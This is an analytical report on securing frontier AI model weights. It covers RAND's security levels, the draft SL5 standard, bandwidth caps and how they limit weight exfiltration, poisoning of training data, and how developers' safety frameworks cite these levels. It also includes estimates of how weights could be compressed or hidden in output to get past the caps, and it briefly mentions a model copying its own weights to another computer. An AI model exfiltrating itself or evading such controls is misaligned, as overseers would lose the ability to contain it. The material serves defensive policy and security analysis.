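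RAND gave no separate estimate for SL4, but a company could not reach it quickly either. The company might have to change how it builds data centres, and RAND suspected that standard cloud services could not provide the necessary isolation. Every piece of hardware would need a security audit, and the gap was particularly large for graphics processors and network cards. RAND generally recommended finishing one level before investing in the next, but said companies that need to climb several levels within a few years should start the slowest work early.

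Two years later, RAND was more hopeful about one kind of SL5 facility, which it said organisations could already build with proven technology. RAND's *Highly Secure Inference Data Centers* (2026) proposes purpose-built sites that run finished models and protect them from the most capable states. The design divides the system into strictly separate parts and uses data diodes, which let information travel in only one direction. Engineers would also prove mathematically that critical components behave as intended.

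This does not overturn the 2024 judgement. The proposed sites have limited connectivity, fixed software and restricted physical access, so RAND recommends them for national security, emergency response and pilot projects. A company could not use one to train its next model or to run a chatbot it updates every few weeks. RAND also urges others to begin detailed design and prototyping, which suggests the sites are still a proposal. SL5 may be achievable for a narrow purpose, but nobody has shown that it is achievable for a frontier developer's whole business. Thiergart and colleagues' 2026 draft SL5 standard covers the work that such a developer would have to start years ahead.

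### When the goal and the measures disagree

RAND was not entirely consistent about how a level's goal relates to its measures. It described the measures as the estimated minimum for meeting the goal, which implies that every company needs them. But it also accepted that the best arrangement for a particular company might differ from the list, and that a company might achieve "similar goals in a slightly different way". Brass-Gershovich and colleagues kept both statements when they adapted the levels to techniques and know-how in 2026. The second statement fits RAND's definitions better, because they define each level by the attackers it stops and mention no particular measure, so the goal has to take priority.

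A company could implement every measure on a list and still miss the goal. It might carry out a measure badly, or the attacker might know a method that RAND's experts did not. Some listed measures may also not work well. SL3 includes honeypots, which are decoys such as a fake copy of the weights that sets off an alarm when someone opens it. RAND noted that many experts consider honeypots ineffective. RAND also described measures that rely on features of AI models, such as filters for malicious inputs, as less reliable than most others.

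A company could also meet the goal by other means. The SL3 list allows for this, since it offers three kinds of interface and the security team can reject any of them or add its own. Replacing a whole category of protection would be harder to justify, because a system is only as secure as its weakest part.

The experts' disagreement about the top levels shows how poorly a level's list of measures could match its goal. The most optimistic told RAND that the SL3 measures were enough to stop every attacker. If they are right, a company that has completed the SL3 list has already met the goal of SL5. But a company could complete all five lists and still not meet that goal if the most pessimistic are right. The experts agreed more on which measures to include than on which contribute most to security, so an assessor would also struggle to say how much a missing measure matters.

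The lists are therefore better for showing that a company falls short of a level than for showing that it has reached it. RAND recommended using them to find out whether a company "consistently falls short" of what experts expect at a level. If a company lacks half the SL3 measures and has nothing in their place, an outsider can reasonably doubt that it would stop a criminal gang. If it has all of them, the outsider knows that it did what experts suggested in 2024, but would still want to know how it performed when skilled people tried to steal the weights.

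RAND wrote in its overview that "the security levels are not meant to be used as a standard", and it also included a disclaimer that the lists are not a complete standard or compliance regime. In the SL3 list, it borrowed measures from two government schemes for contractors but said it did not mean to require any compliance process.

The warnings reflect a trade-off between flexible and prescriptive frameworks. A company can follow a flexible framework faithfully and still be insecure, but a prescriptive one can distract it from its own weaknesses. RAND paired goals with measures but leaned towards prescription because AI developers' systems have much in common.

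Regulators also have to choose between prescribing measures and specifying outcomes. *Governance Approaches to Securing Frontier AI* (Mitch, Malone and colleagues, 2025) studies seven US schemes that enforce security rules in industries such as nuclear power, chemicals and health care. It sketches a government-enforced scheme for AI that uses both kinds of rule, with protection against states among the outcomes. RAND's levels also combine goals and measures, but the sketched scheme has a regulator who reviews each company's security plan, inspects its sites and can order corrections. Nobody has that role for the RAND levels, so a company that meets a level's goal but not its measures, or the reverse, decides for itself which to follow. Google, for example, cites the goals in its safety framework but not the measures.

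## How the levels are being turned into detailed requirements

RAND's lists give security teams goals, but they aren't detailed enough for an engineer to order chips or design a building. The most detailed attempt to go further is the draft SL5 standard by Thiergart and colleagues, which covers only the top level. The SL5 Task Force published it as version 0.1 in March 2026.

### The SL5 Task Force

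The Task Force is a non-profit effort that began in March 2025. According to the Institute for Security and Technology's *The Security Level 5 Taskforce*, it started as a project inside the institute, led by Lisa Thiergart and the institute's chief executive, Philip Reiner. In *Security*, a talk that May, Thiergart (2025) put the group at around 40 people. By the time of the draft, its technical track alone had about 100, including security engineers from AI developers, government specialists and data centre operators. A separate track of senior managers helps steer the work.

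The draft thanks OpenAI's chief information security officer (CISO), Anthropic's deputy CISO and a former Google DeepMind CISO, and states that being listed does not imply endorsement. Staff at AI developers clearly helped write the draft, but this does not commit their companies to following it.

The Task Force wants developers to have the option of SL5 by 2028 or 2029. A company should be able to switch to that level within six months of deciding to. Version 0.1 therefore concentrates on things that take years to arrange and so must be in place before that decision, such as buildings, chips and a programme for vetting staff.

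Thiergart and colleagues mainly have in mind a company that is close to automating AI research. They expect such a company to gain more from using its best model internally than from selling access to it, so it could accept keeping the model off the internet. RAND wanted its levels to also cover models that the public uses online. In her 2025 talk, Thiergart listed as an open question whether a company could still run finished models at all at SL5.

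The draft also covers more than RAND's SL5, because it protects research, software and data as well as weights, and aims to prevent tampering and disruption as well as theft. People may therefore already mean different things by "SL5", depending on which document they have read. Under the draft, each company decides which of its models are dangerous enough to need this protection.

### How an overlay works

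The Task Force wrote its draft as an overlay on NIST SP 800-53, the US government's catalogue of security and privacy controls. Many controls contain blanks for details that NIST leaves to each organisation, such as how often to repeat a check. An overlay keeps the catalogue's text and adds guidance or fills in blanks for a particular use. The SL5 draft does this for 43 controls in ten families, such as access control and personnel security.

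Some of the additions are precise. NIST requires organisations to rescreen their staff but leaves the interval blank, and the draft sets it at 18 months for the least sensitive jobs and 13 months for the most sensitive. Other additions leave a lot open. The control that deals most directly with stolen weights is SC-7(10), "Prevent Exfiltration":

| Part of the control | What it contains |
|---|---|
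| NIST's requirement | "Prevent the exfiltration of information", and test for it at an interval the organisation chooses |
| NIST's discussion | Possible techniques, such as watching for unusual traffic and disconnecting unneeded network interfaces |
| SL5 addition | Hardware that caps how fast data can leave the systems holding the weights |
| Condition | The weights must be much larger than the output that staff need; otherwise the company needs other controls |
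| Left to the company | The size of the cap and how often to test it |

An assessor could use this text to check that a cap exists and that hardware enforces it, but not whether the cap is low enough, because the draft gives no figure and lists the right threshold as an open question.

The Task Force chose the overlay format partly because high-security organisations already use the NIST catalogue and can easily see what SL5 would add. The disadvantage is that the draft is not enough on its own, because a company would also need most of the controls in existing high-security schemes. The Task Force has not yet mapped those controls to SL5, but it plans to build on Impact Level 6, which the US Defense Department uses for cloud systems that hold secret information. Until the mapping is done, a company could carry out all 43 controls and still have ordinary weaknesses that the draft does not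 cover.

### What a company would have to build

The design centres on a network with no connection to the outside world. The network can span several sites, including an office in a city such as San Francisco, if every site meets the same rules. Traffic between sites passes through two encryption devices from different manufacturers, so a flaw in one device does not expose the traffic.

Within this network, the company sets up "Weight Enclaves" for the machines that need direct access to the weights to train the model, run it or study its internals. Each enclave stays in one facility and has no network link to any other enclave. Only code that the company has tested and cryptographically signed may run there, so researchers can't write and run code interactively. The rules are looser in the rest of the network, where AI models can write and run experiments without full human review of the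 code, as long as the experiments stay in confined environments.

The AI chips in an enclave have to enforce some of these rules themselves. They check the signature on each program and prevent the computer that hosts them from reading their memory, so an intruder who takes over the host still can't read the weights. Thiergart and colleagues found that current products fall short. The protections on Nvidia's Blackwell chips partly depend on the host's main processor, and manufacturers do not design chips to resist physical tampering. Approved programs that are harmless alone might also leak the weights when combined. Chip companies need years to add security features, so developers have to ask for them while the design can still change.

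The buildings follow some of the rules in ICD 705, the US intelligence community's standard for rooms where people handle its most sensitive information. The walls, floor and ceiling form an unbroken barrier, and windows are forbidden unless a safety code requires them. Staff may not bring in wireless devices. Shielding stops equipment from leaking information through stray radio signals.

Companies cannot grant government security clearances, so the draft replaces them with five internal sensitivity levels. Applicants fill in a private version of the form that the US government uses for background checks, and for the top two levels, investigators also interview the applicants and their referees. Only staff at the highest level may enter the protected areas without an escort, and at least two of them must be present at all times. The company's own chief security officer or site security manager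 accredits the facility. Thiergart and colleagues acknowledge that this self-certification may not give meaningful assurance.

### The arithmetic of a slow link

Suppose, with invented numbers, that the weights take up one terabyte (8 trillion bits) and that data can leave the enclave at no more than one megabit (one million bits) per second. A thief would need at least 8 million seconds, or about 93 days, to copy the weights out.

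However, a thief could compress the weights first. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) cites preliminary work by Brown and Mazieka, who thought an attacker could probably compress weights to about one bit each, then retrain the model to repair some of the damage. Developers often store each weight in 16 bits, so the stolen file could be a sixteenth of the original size, and the thief would then need less than six days.

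The table compares the hypothetical cap with a fast connection and with RAND's example for SL4, which allows outgoing data equal to 5 per cent of the weights' size each year. The figures are for a one-terabyte model with 16-bit weights, counting each token as four bytes of text.

| Limit on outgoing data | Time to copy the weights | Time after compression | Text the link can carry |
|---|---|---|---|
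| 10 gigabits per second | 13 minutes | 50 seconds | About 310 million tokens a second |
| 1 megabit per second | 93 days | 6 days | About 31,000 tokens a second |
| 12.7 kilobits per second (5 per cent a year) | 20 years | 15 months | About 400 tokens a second |

A one-megabit cap would let out nearly four full copies of the model in a year, about 79 times as much data as RAND's example for the level below would allow. A company with such a cap could truthfully say it had followed the draft's guidance on bandwidth. The draft tells companies to set the limit so that theft takes unacceptably long, but each company decides how long that is.

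Lower caps are safer but allow less useful output. Thiergart and colleagues suggest removing the model's intermediate reasoning from its answers and summarising results before they leave the enclave. The company could also send out only a high-level plan for an experiment and have a less capable model carry it out. *Haiku to Opus in Just 10 bits* (2026) goes further, proposing that the strongest model only answer short questions from a weaker one, which would write the full text. The paper also points out that ordinary language compresses much better than weights do, so a company could lower the cap without losing as much useful output.

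A thief might also hide stolen data in what looks like normal output. *Verifying LLM Inference to Detect Model Weight Exfiltration* (2025) proposes a scheme for moving from SL3 to SL4 by slowing this kind of theft from minutes or hours to days or years. This would help, but RAND did not define the levels by how long one kind of theft takes, and a company with this scheme could still lose its weights to an employee who carries out a storage drive.

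### What the draft leaves unsolved

The bandwidth cap meant to slow theft also makes it harder to train a model across several sites. During training, machines regularly exchange updates that can contain a number for every weight in the model. Sending one update between enclaves over a one-megabit link could take as long as stealing the model. The draft therefore requires staff to carry large amounts of data on encrypted drives. It gives a speculative example in which sites might synchronise once a day this way, but says that training across sites may be infeasible. Ordinary network links would be much more convenient, but Thiergart and colleagues are unsure whether even several encryption devices in a row could secure a long-distance link against a state.

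An isolated network still needs outside data, and an attacker could plant text or code in it that corrupts the model during training or makes it misbehave later. Under the draft, new data waits in a separate area until automated tools have screened it, and people review what the tools flag. SL5 is supposed to stop the most sophisticated attackers, but Thiergart and colleagues say the best available defences are "insufficient against sophisticated adversaries".

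They also doubt that private vetting is enough. They describe their five-tier scheme as the closest companies can feasibly come to government clearances on their own, and say that companies may need government information or new legal powers. *Eight Ways the President Can Secure U.S. AI Companies* (Feldman, Xiao and Dagher, 2026) goes further and argues that Washington should treat the security of AI companies as its own responsibility rather than a private business decision.

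More government involvement would bring its own difficulties. In 2025, Thiergart said that US clearances took too long for the industry and that companies could not replace their many technical staff who were not US citizens. She also thought that separating information as strictly as government programmes usually do would reduce productivity too much. Vetting seems to me the most serious of the three problems, because a company can postpone multi-site training or use less outside data, but it can't do without staff.

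### Evidence that anyone is building it

A web edition of the draft by Thiergart and colleagues, updated in June 2026, was still version 0.1 with 43 controls. MATS's *Lisa Thiergart, Luis Cosio, Guy (SL5 Task Force)*, a page that recruits researchers for a training programme, describes the SL5 Task Force as an "AI Security Tech Lab" that is building mock SL5 data centres in coordination with AI developers. The group also plans a new version of the standard, implementation guidance, and work with NIST on voluntary industry standards. These are the drafters' own plans, and they do not show that any developer has moved its main research onto an SL5 network.

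The best public evidence from a developer comes from Anthropic, whose *Frontier Safety Roadmap* includes a project to test extreme security practices. The project shares the SL5 draft's central idea of an isolated network, although the roadmap does not present it as an implementation of the draft. In May 2026, Anthropic postponed the first phase from 15 May to 30 September to put the resources into more general security improvements. It added that early discussions had left it "skeptical that isolated networks are a feasible path forward" within one to two years.

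By October, Anthropic had built prototypes of its most important workflows under such practices. It put most of the effort into environments where staff could run real workloads and find out how much productivity they would lose, but it did not publish a figure for that loss. It had not focused on matching physical protections, so the prototypes did not test a complete SL5 facility. Anthropic had begun to introduce some of the controls in its working systems and planned to run some models in isolated environments soon.

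The missing figure matters because the argument over isolation is largely about how much it would reduce researchers' output. A developer would have little excuse for waiting if the loss were a few per cent, but it might fear falling behind less careful rivals if the loss were half. Anthropic's October update neither repeats nor withdraws the doubts the company expressed in May.

SL5 may also arrive too late. Anthropic considers it plausible that its models could automate or greatly accelerate the work of large research teams as soon as early 2027. The Task Force designed its standard for roughly this situation, but does not expect SL5 to be available until 2028 or 2029. The Institute for Security and Technology also thought that, without a change of course, developers would probably automate AI research before they reached SL5.

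### What protecting the weights leaves exposed

A bandwidth cap does nothing to stop a researcher from describing a new training method over dinner. In July 2026, Brass-Gershovich and colleagues extended RAND's work to such know-how, which they call "algorithmic insights". They describe 44 ways to steal them. Thirty-eight come from the 2024 report on weights, and the other six are new:

- drawing information out of people in conversation
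- learning from former employees
- watching or listening from outside the premises
- watching or listening from inside
- reading a screen over someone's shoulder
- corrupting training data so that a model later gives away what it has learned about the company's methods

Most of these routes would be poorly suited to stealing a terabyte of model weights, but a valuable idea may be only a few sentences long. The experts whom Brass-Gershovich and colleagues consulted thought even amateurs could exploit many of the easiest routes, such as exposed passwords, badly configured systems or careless former employees.

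The new report defines five insight security levels, ISL1 to ISL5, which use the same classes of attacker as the levels for weights. They rely mainly on dividing knowledge into compartments so that no single person or computer holds all of it.

| Level | Examples of what it adds |
|---|---|
| ISL1 | Intrusion detection; private AI models for internal testing |
| ISL2 | Teams share sensitive research only with those who need it; exit procedures for departing staff |
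| ISL3 | Formal compartments with access lists; labels on sensitive documents; no personal devices for research |
| ISL4 | Encryption between compartments; isolated networks; strict rules on travel and social media |
| ISL5 | Nobody works in more than one of the top compartments; no remote work; living quarters on site |

ISL1 and ISL2 mostly require good office practice. Researchers begin to notice the restrictions at ISL3, and the company has to reorganise how it works at ISL4 and ISL5. Most staff can use a model without reading its weights, but researchers need to know a method to improve it, and they often make progress by combining ideas from several areas.

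The experts generally agreed that the threat was real and that strong security would be expensive, but they disagreed about whether the higher levels were worth this cost. Intelligence veterans mostly thought physical protections such as soundproofing and shielded rooms were essential against states, while some people from ordinary cybersecurity doubted that they were worth the money.

The levels for insights build on the levels for weights, so ISL4 includes the measures of SL4 and adds others. The two kinds of secret are never fully separate, because a thief who studies the weights may learn some of the methods behind them, and a rival with the right methods may be able to train a comparable model without stealing anything else.

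The SL5 draft tries to protect both the model weights and the company's research ideas, but its strongest measure against theft, a limit on bandwidth out of the enclave, protects only the weights. The draft suggests sending high-level experiment plans out of the enclave. These plans may contain the company's best ideas, and they are small enough to pass within the limit. Once they leave, their security depends on the outer network and the people who use it.

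### Whether SL3 and SL4 have anything similar

Developers cite SL3 and SL4 more often than SL5, but there appears to be no comparable control-by-control text for either. A company aiming for either level can work from RAND's list of measures and the US government rules that RAND told it to match. The government rules are detailed and familiar to assessors, but they were not written with model weights in mind. They set no limits, for example, on how many researchers may have direct access to a model or how much output it may release.

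Anyone writing an SL4 standard would have to go through the NIST catalogue again, fill in the values its controls leave blank and decide which of RAND's measures are essential. Deleting the hardest parts of the SL5 draft would not be enough, because the draft leaves out most of the routine controls that SL3 and SL4 depend on. Its isolated networks and intelligence-grade rooms also go well beyond much of what SL4 requires.

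RAND's 2024 lists are more specific than the newer draft in a few places. RAND suggested an annual limit on outgoing data for SL4 and a maximum number of people for each kind of access at SL3. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues built on those lists in 2026 without revising them for weights. A developer that cites SL3 or SL4 today is therefore relying on measures that RAND chose in 2024.

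## How developers' safety frameworks use the levels

Google's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) uses RAND's levels the most, recommending one for each of its five critical thresholds. Anthropic recommends SL4 to the whole industry at two thresholds but has not promised to reach it alone. Most other developers either use their own scale or list protections without one, so an outsider has to work out which RAND level, if any, their wording matches.

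### Who names a level

Magic, an American start-up that builds coding models, cites RAND's report without choosing a level. G42, a technology company in Abu Dhabi, has four security levels of its own. Microsoft and Meta tie security to risk ratings such as "high" and "critical", while OpenAI, Amazon and Cohere mainly list practices. xAI and Naver give the least detail. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) found that xAI stated only that it had "implemented appropriate information security standards", and that Naver described no measures against theft.

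Google's and Anthropic's entries in the table come from their 2026 frameworks. The other entries use wording from December 2025, mostly as METR quoted it, and some of those companies may have revised their frameworks since. Companies write these frameworks themselves and can change them, so the last column shows only how firmly each company words its promise.

| Developer | Document and date of the text | Capability threshold | Level or wording | How firm |
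|---|---|---|---|---|
| Google | Frontier Safety Framework 3.1, April 2026 | Five, from help with weapons to automated AI research | "2+", 3 or 4, following RAND's goals | Recommendation, with alternatives |
| Anthropic | Responsible Scaling Policy 3.4, July 2026 | Help with novel chemical or biological weapons; automated research | Roughly SL4 | Recommendation to the industry |
| Anthropic | As above | Help for people with basic training to make known chemical or biological weapons | ASL-3 protections or better | "Will maintain" |
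| Magic | AGI Readiness Policy, December 2025 | Proficiency at dangerous tasks such as cyberattacks | Measures that draw on RAND's report | "Will implement" |
| G42 | Frontier AI Safety Framework, December 2025 | Biological threats; cyberattacks | Its own levels 1 to 4 | States what security "should" achieve |
| Microsoft | Frontier Governance Framework, December 2025 | High risk | Protection against most cybercrime groups and insiders | "Will be subject to" |
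| Meta | Frontier AI Framework, December 2025 | Moderate, high or critical risk | Limits on who has access, and protection against theft | Qualified at critical risk |
| OpenAI | Preparedness Framework 2, December 2025 | High capability | Six groups of practices | "Will require" |
| Amazon | Frontier Model Safety Framework, December 2025 | Weapons, cyberattacks or automated AI research | Detailed practices, no class of attacker | "Will implement" |
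| Cohere | Secure AI Frontier Model Framework, December 2025 | None for security | A list of core controls | Describes current practice |
| xAI | Risk Management Framework, December 2025 | None for security | "Appropriate" standards | Describes current practice |
| Naver | AI Safety Framework, December 2025 | None for security | No measures for weights | No promise |

Some companies' frameworks resemble RAND's levels without naming them. Microsoft describes its security for high-risk models in nearly the same words as RAND's goal for SL3. For critical risk, it expects to need tamper-resistant workstations and physical limits on bandwidth, which are similar to RAND's measures for SL4. Magic promises measures from RAND's work without specifying a level, while Google cites the levels but leaves out the measures.

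OpenAI has become more specific since 2023. For models with high capability, it now requires practices such as layered defences, access management and auditing. But the passages METR quotes do not specify which attackers these practices should stop, so it is unclear whether OpenAI is aiming for something like SL2 or SL4. OpenAI has not yet decided what security a model with critical capability would need, and expects to update its framework before it has such a model.

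Meta commits less firmly to security at critical risk, its highest level, than at high risk. At high risk, it promises protections to prevent hacking or theft. At critical risk, it limits access to a small number of experts, but promises those protections only as far as is "technically feasible and commercially practicable". Its promise to stop development if it cannot reduce a critical risk partly makes up for this weaker commitment.

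### How researchers graded the frameworks

Stelling and colleagues at SaferAI scored twelve frameworks against 65 weighted criteria adapted from risk management in industries such as aviation and nuclear power. Overall scores ranged from 8 per cent for Cohere to 34 per cent for Anthropic, with a median of 18 per cent. A company that matched the best of its peers on every criterion would have scored 54 per cent, so most companies could have improved a lot by copying their competitors.

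The security scores separate goals from measures, much as RAND does. G42 scored 90 per cent for its goals because it describes what its defences should withstand at each level of capability. Google and Meta scored 75 per cent, but OpenAI scored 10 per cent because it had not said how much security would be enough. For measures, OpenAI scored 40 per cent and Meta scored 10 per cent. Amazon had the highest score, 74 per cent, because it gave nearly three pages of detail, including the names of encryption standards. xAI and Naver scored zero.

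Stelling and colleagues also scored the twelve companies on whether their security goals included numbers. Ten scored zero, but Google scored 50 per cent because it cites RAND's levels and links them to capability thresholds. That score seems generous, because RAND defined its attacker classes with budgets and headcounts but did not say what probability of stopping them counts as "likely". Most of the numbers a company could act on, such as how many people may use the weights, are in the measures Google left out.

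The companies offered little evidence that their measures would achieve their goals. Amazon scored highest on this, with 50 per cent, because it mathematically verifies some of its protections. Eight companies scored 10 per cent or less. Only Anthropic and OpenAI described substantial outside checks on whether their security was sufficient, and both scored 25 per cent.

These grades are for documents, so a company with excellent defences but a short framework would score badly. Stelling and colleagues acknowledge that written commitments may not reflect practice, that scoring involves judgement, and that they checked whether commitments were present rather than how good they were. Google and Anthropic have since replaced the versions of their frameworks that were current at the time.

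### Google's five thresholds

Google calls its main thresholds "critical capability levels". For each one, it recommends a security level as the minimum that all frontier developers should apply, and gives reasons for protecting the weights and for not recommending stricter security.

| What the model can do | Level | Why theft would matter | Why not a higher level |
|---|---|---|---|
| Help people with low or medium resources cause severe harm with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons | 2+ | Defences against some of these weapons are hard to build | The people it would help most are unlikely to be as good at theft as an OC3 group |
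| Help with high-impact cyberattacks that cause severe harm | 2+ | Well-resourced states might want the model | Automated defences and social adaptation could limit the harm, so the cost to innovation is probably not justified |
| Systematically change beliefs and behaviour in high-stakes situations | 2+ | Manipulation could cause severe harm | The harm would develop more slowly, and society could defend itself |
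| Substantially accelerate AI progress | 3 | A thief could advance faster to more powerful models | The acceleration would come from models combined with a company's workflows, not from the weights alone |
| Replace any Google team that works on AI capabilities, at a similar cost | 4, for the whole field | A thief with enough computing power could soon have far more capable AI | Google accepts that the cost to innovation may be substantial |

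Google added level "2+", which builds on RAND's SL2 with measures against insiders and well-resourced non-state attackers. These measures include background checks, a specialist insider-risk team, and testers who imitate advanced hacking groups. Version 3.0 of the framework recommended plain level 2 for the same three thresholds, so the change is an improvement. The new level also provides a name for partial protection between SL2 and SL3.

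But the attackers Google added are the ones that define SL3. Google says the extra measures should "address" the risks these attackers pose, but does not say that 2+ would probably stop them. The label therefore does not show how far a company has progressed from SL2 to SL3.

Google's reason for stopping at 2+ for weapons is weak, because whoever steals the weights could pass them on to others. A criminal gang could sell stolen weights or post them online, and people with few resources could then use them. Meta's LLaMA spread after someone posted its weights online. As AI makes novices better at hacking, such people may also become able to steal the weights themselves.

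The argument about research acceleration is better. A thief who takes only the weights does not get the software, data and staff that help the original company use them. This makes the theft less valuable, but how much less depends on how easily the thief could assemble equivalents, and a rival AI developer might already have them.

In Google's framework, a numbered level means controls that are "generally aligned" with the RAND level of the same number. Google explains in a footnote that it has adopted RAND's goals and principles but not its lists of measures, and quotes RAND's disclaimer that the lists are not a complete standard. This is a fair reading of RAND, and it leaves Google free to rely on its existing infrastructure.

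The disadvantage is that outsiders have little to check. Google says level 3 "may include" measures to stop one person from gaining access alone, harden infrastructure and prevent data theft. Level 4 may also include isolating the weights and better data centre security. RAND's lists are far more detailed. Google could meet the goals by other means, and it tests its infrastructure by trying to break in. However, the framework does not define a test result that would show that a level 3 system can stop a criminal gang.

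Google can also accept less than the recommended level, so none of the five thresholds obliges it to reach a particular level. It may continue developing or deploying a model if it judges the security adequate on other grounds, for example because other companies protect similar models to the same degree. It may also decide that the benefits of openly releasing the weights outweigh the risks.

Google also applies the levels to the threat of a model copying its own weights to another computer, which RAND did not design them for. Google acknowledges the poor fit but considers RAND's framework the most useful reference in the area. Some of the same protections would help, such as limits on outgoing data. But RAND's attacker classes describe people, budgets and months of work, so a level is a poor measure of how well a company could contain a capable model already running on its network.

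### How Anthropic's ASL-3 differs from RAND's SL3

Anthropic's ASL-3 Security Standard has a similar name to SL3 and covers many of the same attackers. Version 2.2 of its policy required the company to be "highly protected against most attackers' attempts" to steal weights. These attackers included hacktivists, criminal groups, terrorists, corporate spies and employees, as well as state programmes that use broad, untargeted techniques. The requirement did not cover insiders working for a state or, after an amendment in May 2025, any other sophisticated insiders.

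| Attacker | Does SL3 cover them? | Does ASL-3 cover them? |
|---|---|---|
| Criminal gangs, terrorists and corporate spies | Yes | Yes |
| States' untargeted attacks | Yes | Yes |
| Employees in general | Yes | Yes |
| Sophisticated insiders who do not work for a state | Yes, if they act alone or for a gang | No |
| Agents whom a state plants among the staff | No, protection starts at SL4 | No |
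| States' targeted operations | No, protection starts at SL4 | No |

The inclusion of some state programmes may make ASL-3 look stronger than SL3, but RAND already counts low-priority attacks by capable groups as OC2.

The main difference between ASL-3 and SL3 is whether they cover capable employees who have no connection to a state. In its list of changes, Anthropic describes them as the "relatively small number of employees who might be capable of model theft" and judges that they do not significantly affect the risk. RAND's goal for SL3 includes protecting against them. A company where one dishonest engineer could still steal the model could therefore meet ASL-3 but not SL3's goal.

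The two standards also call for different evidence. RAND lists security measures, whereas to meet ASL-3, Anthropic has to model the threats, follow established security frameworks, plan audits, and show how it protects models on a partner's systems. The audits should include tests by well-known outside experts.

Anthropic published a non-binding list of planned controls for ASL-3 in October 2024, and the list is still on its page about updates to the policy (Anthropic, 2026). Several people would have to approve access to the weights, and that access would be temporary. Researchers would get tools that do not expose the weights. Security staff would set out fake weights as decoys and search the premises for hidden surveillance devices. Much of this resembles RAND's SL3 list, but Anthropic's list does not set a maximum number of people with access or require two independent layers of defence.

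### Four meanings of "level 3"

G42's level 3 is much more ambitious than the others. Its security should resist "even concerted attempts, with support from state programs" to steal weights or important algorithmic secrets, which is closer to RAND's SL4 or SL5. At level 2, a state-sponsored organisation should already be highly unlikely to obtain the weights.

Two hypothetical thefts show how much the choice of scale matters. In one, an engineer with access to the weights sells them to a criminal gang. In the other, a foreign intelligence agency spends a year on a targeted operation.

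| Scale | Should level 3 stop the engineer? | Should level 3 stop the agency? |
|---|---|---|
| RAND's SL3 | Yes | No |
| Google's security level 3 | Yes, if Google follows RAND's goal | No |
| Anthropic's ASL-3 | No, if the engineer counts as a sophisticated insider | No |
| G42's security level 3 | Yes | Yes |

A company that says it has reached "level 3" tells the public very little unless it also names the scale. Even when two companies refer to RAND, readers need to know whether each has adopted RAND's security goal for that level, its recommended measures, or both.

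### What Anthropic changed in 2026

Anthropic's previous policy committed it not to train or deploy models capable of catastrophic harm without safeguards that kept the risk acceptable. Version 3.0, which took effect in February 2026, separated what Anthropic plans to do by itself from what it thinks the whole industry should do. Anthropic says of the industry recommendations that it "cannot commit to following them unilaterally". Anthropic (2026) still listed version 3.4 as current on 2 December.

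| Capability threshold | Anthropic's own plan | Recommended weight security for the industry |
|---|---|---|
| Help with known chemical or biological weapons | ASL-3 protections or better | Precautions against opportunistic theft |
| Help with novel chemical or biological weapons | Protections at least as strong as ASL-3, for more kinds of use | Roughly SL4 |
| Automated research and development | Ambitious security research, and AI that monitors all important AI development work | Roughly SL4, with controls on insiders up to the chief executive |

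Anthropic plans to do more than it asks of the industry at the threshold for known weapons, but less than it asks at the other two. In its February 2026 risk report, Anthropic acknowledged that defence against well-resourced attackers would become more important as its models improved. Its roadmap includes work on this, which Anthropic describes as public goals that it will grade itself on, not hard commitments.

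SL4 may also be too low for Anthropic's goal. Anthropic says that at the automated research threshold, developers should show that even teams backed by the most powerful states could not do much more harm by stealing weights. But SL4 does not cover these states' top-priority operations, and a government might well make the theft a top priority if it thought a stolen model could put it ahead in AI.

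Anthropic allows for some of this by saying that the required security depends on the strongest plausible attackers outside a credible safety regime. If a powerful state were outside such a regime, developers could need more than SL4. The requirement could also fall, because developers inside the regime would not have to treat each other as threats. Anthropic's "roughly SL4" is therefore an estimate that depends on international politics, whereas RAND defines SL4 by a fixed class of attacker.

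Anthropic has also stopped listing the controls that future models will need, because it found such lists too rigid. It now prefers to specify what a developer should be able to argue and which attackers the argument has to cover. It acknowledges that companies may have very different ideas of what counts as a good argument. Google adopted RAND's goals without the measures, which is also more flexible but leaves similar room for disagreement.

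### Deciding when a threshold has been crossed

A framework's security level takes effect only when someone decides that a model has crossed the threshold. Anthropic (2026), in its explanation of version 3.0, said this decision had been much harder than it expected. Its models passed most of the quick biology tests, so it could no longer argue strongly that the risk was low, but the results were not strong evidence that the risk was high. Longer laboratory studies also gave ambiguous results, and by the time they finished, more powerful models were available.

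Models cross Anthropic's threshold for automated research if they could replace all of the company's research scientists and engineers at no more than five times the cost. They also cross it if Anthropic observes or expects a doubling in the rate of AI progress that is plausibly due in large part to automation and seems likely to lead to further acceleration.

Doubling the rate means fitting two years of normal progress into one. In Anthropic's example, computing power and algorithms each improve threefold in a normal year, for a combined ninefold gain. Two years of this multiply to 9 × 9 = 81, so AI would have to produce roughly an 81-fold gain in a single year. This is a much stricter test than doubling researchers' productivity.

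Anthropic has now decided that it meets this threshold. Zinner (2026), in *Derived from Lagging Indicators*, quotes a securities filing of 10 November in which the company based this decision on its overall rate of progress and its expectations for future models. It did not think its current models were enough to meet the threshold. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) considered it plausible that Anthropic's models had already crossed the threshold by 15 July, but according to Zinner, most of the relevant researchers at both organisations leaned towards thinking that they had not.

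The decision puts Anthropic's own plans into effect, including the security research and monitoring, but does not oblige the company to reach SL4. Under the policy, Anthropic must also obtain an outside review if it publishes a heavily redacted risk report about a model that has crossed the threshold. It is unclear which model this would be, because the decision was about future models and the company said it was still "evaluating the implications".

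Google could recommend a different level for the same event. It recommends level 3 when AI substantially accelerates progress, and level 4 only when AI can fully automate a research team's work. A doubling of the rate would presumably count as substantial, so Google would recommend level 3 while Anthropic would recommend roughly SL4, even though both companies refer to RAND's scale.

### Should one company go first?

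Google's and Anthropic's strongest recommendations depend on what other companies do. Google emphasises that the whole frontier AI field must adopt level 4. It believes its recommended levels will have "limited social utility" unless the entire field adopts them.

Anthropic argued that a careful company could make the world less safe by stopping alone. Others would continue, the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace, and the careful company would lose its ability to do safety research at the frontier. Anthropic also blamed slow government action and a political climate that favoured competition over regulation. It could have defined its highest standards to be easy to meet, but thought this would defeat their purpose.

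Anthropic gave SL5 as an example of what one company cannot do, citing RAND's 2024 judgement that it was not yet possible. That judgement is good evidence about SL5, but it is a much weaker reason not to commit to SL4, which Anthropic recommends and RAND did not call impossible.

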